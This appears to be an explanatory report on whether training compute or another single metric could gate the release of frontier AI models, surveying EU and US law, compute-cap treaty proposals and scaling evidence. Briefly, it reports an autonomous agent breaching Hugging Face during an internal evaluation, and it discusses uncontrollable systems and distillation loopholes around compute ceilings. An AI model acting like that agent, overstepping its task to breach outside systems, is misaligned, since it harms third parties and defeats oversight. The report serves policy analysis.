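# Single metrics as gates for releasing frontier AI models

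## What does it mean to gate a release on one number?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build such models. They train a model on an enormous amount of data, test it, and then decide whether to release it, either as an online service or as a file that anyone can download. Regulators worry most about large harms. A model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or it could act in ways its developer never intended.

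Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so anyone who wants a firm rule about release has to choose something measurable and set a threshold for it. The simplest such rule uses one number, such as the amount of computation used in training, the hours of testing, or the score on an exam. The developer releases the model if its number is on the permitted side of the threshold and withholds it otherwise.

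### Gates, filters and proxies

A gate is a rule that lets a developer release a model, or train it further, only if a stated condition holds. Aviation regulators, for example, limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. An aircraft design that exceeds the limit is not allowed to carry passengers.

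A filter picks out models for closer scrutiny without deciding whether they can be released. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of European law on online platforms, which requires a platform with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of its service. Reaching that number does not force the platform to shut down.

A limit can be a floor, which a developer must reach, or a ceiling, which it must not pass. For example, a floor might require at least 500 hours of testing before release, and a ceiling might cap training compute at 10<sup>27</sup> operations (both figures are invented). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations.

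A proxy is a quantity that people measure because they cannot measure the thing they care about. A minimum driving age uses years as a proxy for judgement at the wheel, though some seventeen-year-olds drive more carefully than some adults. Every number that might be used to decide whether to release an AI model is also a proxy, and its usefulness depends largely on how closely it correlates with the danger the model poses.

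A loose proxy for danger does far more damage in a gate than in a filter. Suppose the rule is to release a model if its measured number M is no higher than a limit T. This rule can hold back a harmless model or let out a dangerous one. Lowering T causes more of the first mistake and less of the second, and raising T does the reverse. Only a better proxy reduces both. In a filter, a harmless model above T only gets extra testing, so a regulator can set T low and catch nearly every worrying model. In a gate, that model can't be released. This creates pressure to set T high, and a higher T lets more dangerous models through.

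Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion from a general principle. They argue that cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and less definitive requirements, and that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. A ban on release is about as burdensome and definitive as a requirement can be. They therefore want regulators to use training compute only as an "initial filter", and to study a model more closely before deciding what safeguards it needs.

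The words "only if" make a condition necessary for release, but not necessarily sufficient. A minimum number of testing hours, for example, could be one gate among ten. For one number to decide a release, meeting the limit must also be enough on its own, which is a much stronger claim and harder to defend.

A release gate also cannot prevent harm that a model causes before it is released. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A gate on further training might have prevented the breach, if its limit had been set at the right level.

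### Four kinds of number

The candidates differ in what they describe, and this largely settles what form a limit would take and how early anyone could apply it.

| What the number describes | Candidates | Form of the limit | When someone can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went into the model | Training compute | Ceiling | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards |
| Effort spent on checking it | Testing time, testing compute, safety staff or money | Floor | As the work proceeds |
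| What the model can do | Prediction error, benchmark scores | Usually a ceiling on ability | After training, once someone runs the tests |
| Estimated risk | Probability and severity of harm | Ceiling | After testing and a study of likely uses and misuses |

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its prediction error, called log-perplexity, is its average error on text it did not see in training. Lower error means a more capable model, so a gate that limits ability sets a minimum error. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored test tasks. Most benchmarks measure ability, but some measure good behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, and a gate on those would set a minimum score.

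Measures of effort differ from the other numbers because they describe what the developer did, not the model. A thousand hours of testing counts the same whether the testers found nothing or something terrible. Requiring a minimum amount of effort can ensure that somebody looked, but it doesn't determine what should happen afterward.

The Frontier Model Forum compares compute, ability and risk, but not effort. It says compute is the easiest to measure but has the least direct link to harm. Estimated risk has the most direct link, but reliable estimates are very hard to produce for AI, which lacks the historical data that other industries use. The Forum regards ability, which falls between the two, as a workable compromise.

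A capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards, is usually first defined in words, not as a number. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. To turn that description into a number, someone has to choose a test and a pass mark, and the test score is itself a proxy for the ability described.

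### Five tests for a candidate

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute useful to regulators. Five of them work as tests for any number that might serve as a gate:

1. The number tracks danger. When it rises (or falls, for prediction error), the risk of serious harm should rise too. Heim and Koessler call this the most important feature of training compute and perhaps the most controversial.
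2. Someone can measure it cheaply. A developer can calculate training compute from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use, with little effort. A good estimate of risk takes a great deal more.
3. The developer knows it before release. The number of users fails here, since a model has none until it is out.
4. Outsiders can verify it. A company that rents out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Checking what a model can do may require access to sensitive details.
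5. It is hard to evade without also reducing the danger. A developer that cuts training compute, with the same methods, gets a weaker model. A developer that wants a particular score on a particular benchmark may be able to get it and leave the model's abilities nearly unchanged.

What they call cost-tracking is the feature that does not apply to a release gate. Training compute rises with the cost of training, which they put at roughly $7 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup>, so a threshold spares start-ups and university groups. That is a good reason to use compute as a filter, but it has little bearing on whether a given model is safe to release.

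Heim and Koessler drew up the list to explain what is good about training compute, so the list favors it. They were also thinking about filters rather than gates. A number can easily meet the criteria for cost, timing and verification and still be useless as a gate, because a gate relies entirely on the number's link to danger.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and governments to enforce it, and that thresholds should be justified, allow for uncertainty and be future-proof. The questionnaire also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, easy to communicate and internationally harmonised, but the paper's summary of what the experts agreed on includes none of these. The experts' preferences therefore overlap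 with the five tests on verification, but a quantitative threshold was not a high priority for them.

Future-proofing has no separate test above, but it belongs with the first, because a limit that tracked danger in 2024 but no longer does in 2026 fails that test in 2026. The survey is not a wholly independent check, since Schuett works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim and Koessler wrote their paper.

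### Why people want one number anyway

The most obvious attraction of a single number is predictability. A developer that knows the limit in advance can plan a training run around it, which is useful when the run costs tens of millions of dollars. In a related argument, the Frontier Model Forum favors setting thresholds of any kind in advance because safeguards against biological or cyber misuse can take a long time to build, and safety decisions may become ad hoc without agreed limits.

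Checking a measured number against a limit is also quick, whereas a proper risk assessment can delay a product for weeks. And the limit is the same for every company. A company that holds back a model on its own judgement may lose customers to a less cautious rival, but this is less of a worry when the rival has to meet the same limit.

Then there is discretion, which I suspect most supporters of a fixed number care about more than speed.<br>

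It is harder to influence a number than an official, and the people who would otherwise make the decision have interests of their own. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how companies set and apply thresholds, and that a company may underestimate a risk, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit. Government reviewers face pressure too. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that officials at the small federal centre that tests AI models had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to suit the industry.

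A fixed limit makes it harder, but far from impossible, to use discretion in a release decision, because the discretion moves to whoever chooses the limit and whoever takes the measurement. Aviation limits are based on empirical data and well-understood failure modes. Limits for frontier AI are based on much less, so they can look precise and still be largely guesses.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. If a release worth billions of dollars depends on one number, the developer has a strong incentive to change that number, and the easiest way to do so may not reduce the danger. The law has several variants, which weaken a threshold in different ways.

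### Who decides at the end of 2026

Each leading AI company writes a safety framework that sets out in advance what would make a model risky enough to need closer inspection or stronger safeguards. Capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold in these frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The company's own staff usually judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Besides the frameworks, there is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies agreed to set up four layers of control: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee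 of the board. None of these is a numerical limit on release, and no court can enforce the accord.

The original text had no firm deadlines and left the consequences of non-compliance unclear, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January.

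The federal government has a filter that uses a test score, which began with Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026). Agencies must develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners. Their participation is voluntary, and under one of its clauses, the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

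*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The report comes from a small news site and deserves some caution. If it is right, the government has already restricted exports of frontier models based on a finding about safeguards rather than a numerical limit.

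AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that state laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to determine which models face extra requirements.

Congress may go further and create a real gate. Under the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review could last 30 days and be extended by another 30, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. These numbers limit how long the review can take, but the decision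 about the model would still be a matter of judgement.

Another pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses dollar thresholds to determine which systems it covers. Broadband Breakfast reported that it would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if an operator offers them to others, earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown once it had consulted other officials. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects support from both parties for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because different parties control Congress and the White House.

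## How do current laws use training compute, and could it decide releases?

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to identify the most powerful AI models. The European Union, the Biden administration, California and New York have all set thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP). In each case, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on extra duties but can still release the model. Some researchers and campaigners want to ban training above a certain threshold.

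### Counting the operations

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds text through the model and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. A rule of thumb gives the total amount of work:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter per token. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations per token.

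Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The figure is almost four times the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but well under half the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

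The formula assumes that every token passes through the whole model. Some newer designs send each token through only part of it, and for those designs N should be the number of parameters each token uses.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> in a week. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, and more in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests comparing the two methods' results as one way to check a developer's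 declared figure.

Agreeing on which operations to count is harder. After the main training run, known as pre-training, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on selected examples or on feedback about its answers. Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count. They found that it usually added about 1% to pre-training compute, and thought that recounting each time would be a burden for little gain, since developers may fine-tune the same model many times. They also acknowledged that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

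The recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain the purpose of its articles, take the broader view, counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim has since moved in that direction. The 2025 study, which he co-wrote, recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. It adds that this advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before several companies released models that specialise in reasoning.

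### The EU's line at 10<sup>25</sup>

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a large effect on the EU market, either because of a model's wide reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

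Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (legal text as of 27 July 2026), a model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This presumption is enough to classify it as a model with systemic risk, and nobody has to test the model first.

The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must then notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks from when the model crosses the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs carefully, so they often know in advance. The duty to notify can therefore begin before training ends, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

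The provider can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop from the day it informs the provider, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the compute threshold, so a provider can't delay them by arguing a weak case.

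The Commission can also designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup>, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. Being above 10<sup>25</sup> is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have the label.

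Providers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

Providers can show that they comply with their duties by following a code of practice or by other adequate means. None of these duties limits training compute, so a provider that fulfils them can put a model on the market even if it was trained with a hundred times the threshold compute.

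The EU also has a lower compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission says this is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset, which by the formula above would be about 17 trillion tokens. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than the EU's main threshold.

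Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, although models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Commission can now evaluate models before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's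 *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The Commission's power under Article 93 is the closest the Act comes to a release gate. The Commission may use it where it is "necessary and appropriate", and the article contains no compute figure. Officials therefore decide what to do about a particular model, although the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold helps determine which models the Commission examines most closely.

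### The American lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's. Companies had to tell the government about models above it, report how they protected the model's weights (its parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Heim and Koessler noted that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that large. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

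The order set a much lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, presumably because a specialised tool needs far less compute than a chatbot to become useful in biology. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this separate threshold made sense. The link between compute and ability is less well established for biological tools, where data quality matters much more. These tools also take roughly a hundred times less compute to train, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers.

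The federal government no longer has a general compute line, and the filter in Trump's June 2026 order uses a cyber benchmark instead.

California and New York have kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and added a test of company size. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by that threshold, counting compute from later fine-tuning as well as the original run, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue figures. A company with little revenue can therefore train a very large model without facing the heaviest duties.

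| Rule | Compute line (operations) | Other test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The Commission can add models below the line | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological sequence models | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
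| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

A developer that breaks these duties can face penalties, but none of the four rules makes it illegal to release a model because of its training compute, however large.

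The tenfold gap between the European and American lines partly reflects different aims. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier of training compute at 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the EU's line covered the leading models, while Biden's was meant for models that did not exist yet. Both are reasonable places to start asking questions about a model, but it would be much harder to defend both as the point where a model becomes too dangerous to release.

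### The case for a filter

Heim and Koessler's argument for compute starts from its correlation with risk. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm when they are misused or fail. Each of these relationships is imperfect, and better algorithms further weaken the connection between compute and risk over time.

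They still prefer it as an initial filter, partly because a company can estimate its compute before it starts training. A regulator can therefore ask for strong protection against theft during the run.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the same case in terms of cost. It argues that if regulators assessed each model's actual risks, as critics of compute thresholds want, every new model would need expensive tests, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. With a threshold just above the current generation, only a handful of companies would have to test. If their models turned out to be harmless, the regulator could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

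In the essay's view, it would be "foolish" to let compute alone decide deployment, because many large models may not pose the risks in question. Restrictions should depend instead on tests for dangerous abilities, a position Heim and Koessler share. For example, by July 2024 developers or outside analysts had put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and two models from the start-up Inflection above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If that threshold had been a legal limit, all four would have been illegal in Europe, although according to Transformer the models of the time gave a would-be bioweapon maker little more help than a Google search.

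Raising the ceiling to 10<sup>26</sup> would have allowed the release of all of them, along with every other model then known. A ceiling that no model reaches does little harm, but it also doesn't stop the release of a dangerous model below it.

Heim and Koessler do allow some safety measures on the basis of compute alone. For example, a developer might have to secure the weights of any model above a compute threshold, as long as it can relax the security once tests show that the model is harmless. The same reasoning could support a temporary hold on release that starts when a model crosses the threshold and ends with an evaluation. The hold would constrain developers, but the evaluation would still decide whether the model was released.

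Having to update the threshold creates another problem for a gate. The Commission has a legal duty to amend the EU threshold when technology makes this necessary, and as of July 2026 it was still 10<sup>25</sup>. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. This can work for a filter, since a regulator with limited staff may well want to start with those models. A gate set this way would ban them however safe they were, then allow them a few years later because developers had built larger ones.

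### Proposals for a hard cap

Those who want a ban on large training runs mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. They worry that developers may soon build a system that humans cannot control, rather than that they may release one harmful product. They think it may be too late by the time anyone can test such a system.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about artificial superintelligence for many years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

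Compute is practical to ban because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Under the treaty, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and keep large groups of them in monitored facilities. A group would count as large if it exceeded the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high would be disastrous, and because better algorithms and data will let developers do more with the same compute. They also want to restrict research into better training methods. Without that restriction, a compute cap would slow progress at first but gradually stop working.

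Whether the treaty's cap is worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks the disaster is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and on that view it matters little if the treaty blocks many harmless models. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and would impose costs on industry. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million, or who thinks developers will notice trouble in time, would see the cap as an enormous loss for almost no benefit.

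The treaty would let people go on using existing AI. Llama 3.1 405B, at 38 times the limit, would presumably stay in use, while a new model trained with a twentieth of the compute would be illegal. This makes sense if the aim is to stop the frontier from advancing, but it would be a very odd way to decide which individual models are safe to release.

Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher cap in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He would limit training to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and running a model to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. About 320,000 A100 chips at full speed would reach the second limit, and they would take about 116 days to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The limit on running matters because a developer can improve a finished model's results by giving it more computation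 for each answer.

Aguirre also counts training compute more broadly than the laws do. The count excludes discarded trial models, but if a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, it includes the larger model's compute. This makes it harder to stay under the cap by splitting the work between several models, though someone would have to trace where all the training data came from.

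Exceeding the cap would be enough to stop a release, but models under it would still face other requirements. Aguirre sorts these models by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model that is strong in at least two of the three would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. National authorities would have to approve the safety case before the model could be deployed.

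Others have suggested figures in between. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists thresholds of 10<sup>24</sup> from Trager and others and 10<sup>25</sup> from the campaign group PauseAI. An earlier draft treaty, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, under which countries would meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

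The caps of 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> differ by a factor of a thousand. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the lower cap would stop a $700,000 training run and the higher one would allow runs up to $700 million. Part of the gap comes from different views about how much AI progress to permit. A gate needs one number, but the evidence about danger at a given amount of compute is also too thin to narrow the range much.

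A hard cap applies before the model exists, so unlike a release gate, it could help prevent harm during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face breach. Developers can't use a test score that early because they have to train the model before they can test it.

### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI at the company level. A law would apply to a developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, or on computing power. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

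Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute thresholds mainly because they consider a model a poor unit to regulate. Companies now combine several models with other software, and the resulting system's abilities also depend on how much computing power they use to run it. The training compute of any one model may therefore be a weak indicator of what the system can do. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a regulator could easily keep it current.

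One example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Critics said that as computing prices fell, more developers would cross that threshold, including many far from the frontier. The bill's supporters later added a condition that the model must have cost at least $100 million to train. This helped with the problem of falling prices, but whether the bill applied still depended on the model.

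A rule for companies can also cover dangers that have little to do with a released model's properties. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or someone might steal a secret new training method. A large developer would have to guard against these dangers even in a year when it released nothing.

Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue test would miss a well-funded start-up that spends billions on training before it sells anything. A spending test would cover that start-up. Both would miss a small firm that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, although a high compute threshold would probably miss it too.

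No such test could decide releases, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not suggest that one should. One company may release both a small translation model and a system that can break into power grids, and its annual spending does not differ between them.

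## How well does training compute track danger, and how can it be evaded?

Every compute threshold is based on the assumption that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. The evidence for this is good for average ability but much weaker for the particular abilities that worry regulators. Developers also keep finding ways to improve a model while adding little to the compute that a threshold counts.

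### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate a model's prediction error to the resources spent on training it. In the simplest version, error falls as a power of compute:

L ∝ C<sup>−0.15</sup>

L is the prediction error and C is the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, take the exponent from DeepMind's experiments with its Chinchilla model. By this formula, 14.4% more compute lowers the error by 2%, and ten times as much lowers it by about 29%. Erben and colleagues show that larger training runs also tended to reach lower error among 231 language models.

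But prediction error is averaged over a vast amount of ordinary text, and regulators worry about much narrower abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any one of them.

Hooker makes the same point more forcefully in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which she wrote while running the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She notes that models' ability to write code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities improve erratically or seem to appear all at once. Many scaling laws also rest on fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires training a whole model.

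To set a gate, a regulator would need to know roughly how much compute it takes to train a model that can give serious help with a biological weapon, and scaling laws don't predict that.

### The same ability for less compute

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given ability with less compute each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

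For language models the estimates are higher and vary much more. A common one is about 3 times a year, and another is about 6 times, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Estimates of how fast other developers catch up with an ability that someone has already demonstrated run from 16 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale to compare models that have no tests in common. It finds faster gains than earlier work did, but the results are broadly consistent.

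Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The table shows what each estimate would mean for later models with the same ability.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed two years later | Time until 10<sup>25</sup> is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 months |
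| 60 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 7 months |

A ceiling just below 10<sup>26</sup> would block the first such model but, within months, allow another with the same ability. On the 60-fold estimate, after two years, training a model with that ability would take less compute than even the EU's 10<sup>23</sup> threshold for general-purpose models.

The catch-up figures are arguably the right ones for a gate, even though they look extreme. A gate has to stop even the dangerous model trained with the least compute, whoever builds it, and later developers can use less compute by copying published methods or training on a leading model's output.

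Efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold less when it is used as a filter. Erben and colleagues point out that companies have tended to put these gains into larger training runs instead of spending less, so the most capable models have still been among those trained with the most compute.

### A small share of the compute, a large share of the gain

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote a joint post about counting compute with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. (Google builds models that these thresholds cover.) They identified three problems: some kinds of training improve a model far more per operation than others, developers spend compute on things the usual count leaves out, and a finished product's abilities also depend on what surrounds the model.

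Reasoning training is the main example of the first problem. After pre-training, the developer trains the model to work through hard problems step by step, usually by rewarding it for correct answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, at its high setting. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI thinks the same amount of further pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

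These are best guesses, because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o or published the compute for either. Part of the gain also comes from o1 spending longer on each answer rather than from its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published more about its models. The score of its R1-Zero model on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

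Suppose that GPT-4o took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train (an invented figure). Then o1 took at most 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and only a ceiling between those two figures could block o1 and still allow GPT-4o.

Counting reasoning training more heavily would help, but nobody knows the right weight. Epoch AI says that reasoning training works better on a strong base model, and that researchers don't understand such interactions between kinds of training well. The weight would probably also need frequent revision, because compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, according to Epoch AI.

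Small models can also gain a lot from narrow training. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% of the compute used for its original training. Such models seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, which is somewhat reassuring for regulators worried about general ability but less so for those worried about a single dangerous skill.

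### Compute that the count leaves out

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". These outputs carry more information than raw text, so the student needs much less training of its own. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

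Most counting rules include the student's training and ignore the teacher's. Under a release ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company could train a teacher with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, keep it in-house, and release a student trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> that can do nearly as much. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that this may not work under the EU AI Act, because the Commission can also classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators. A gate that used compute alone would not have that protection.

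Models can also write training data for other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, according to Epoch AI. The recitals of the EU AI Act count this compute toward the trained model's total. Erben and colleagues would exclude it when other developers could reuse the data, just as nobody counts the effort people put into writing the internet text that models train on.

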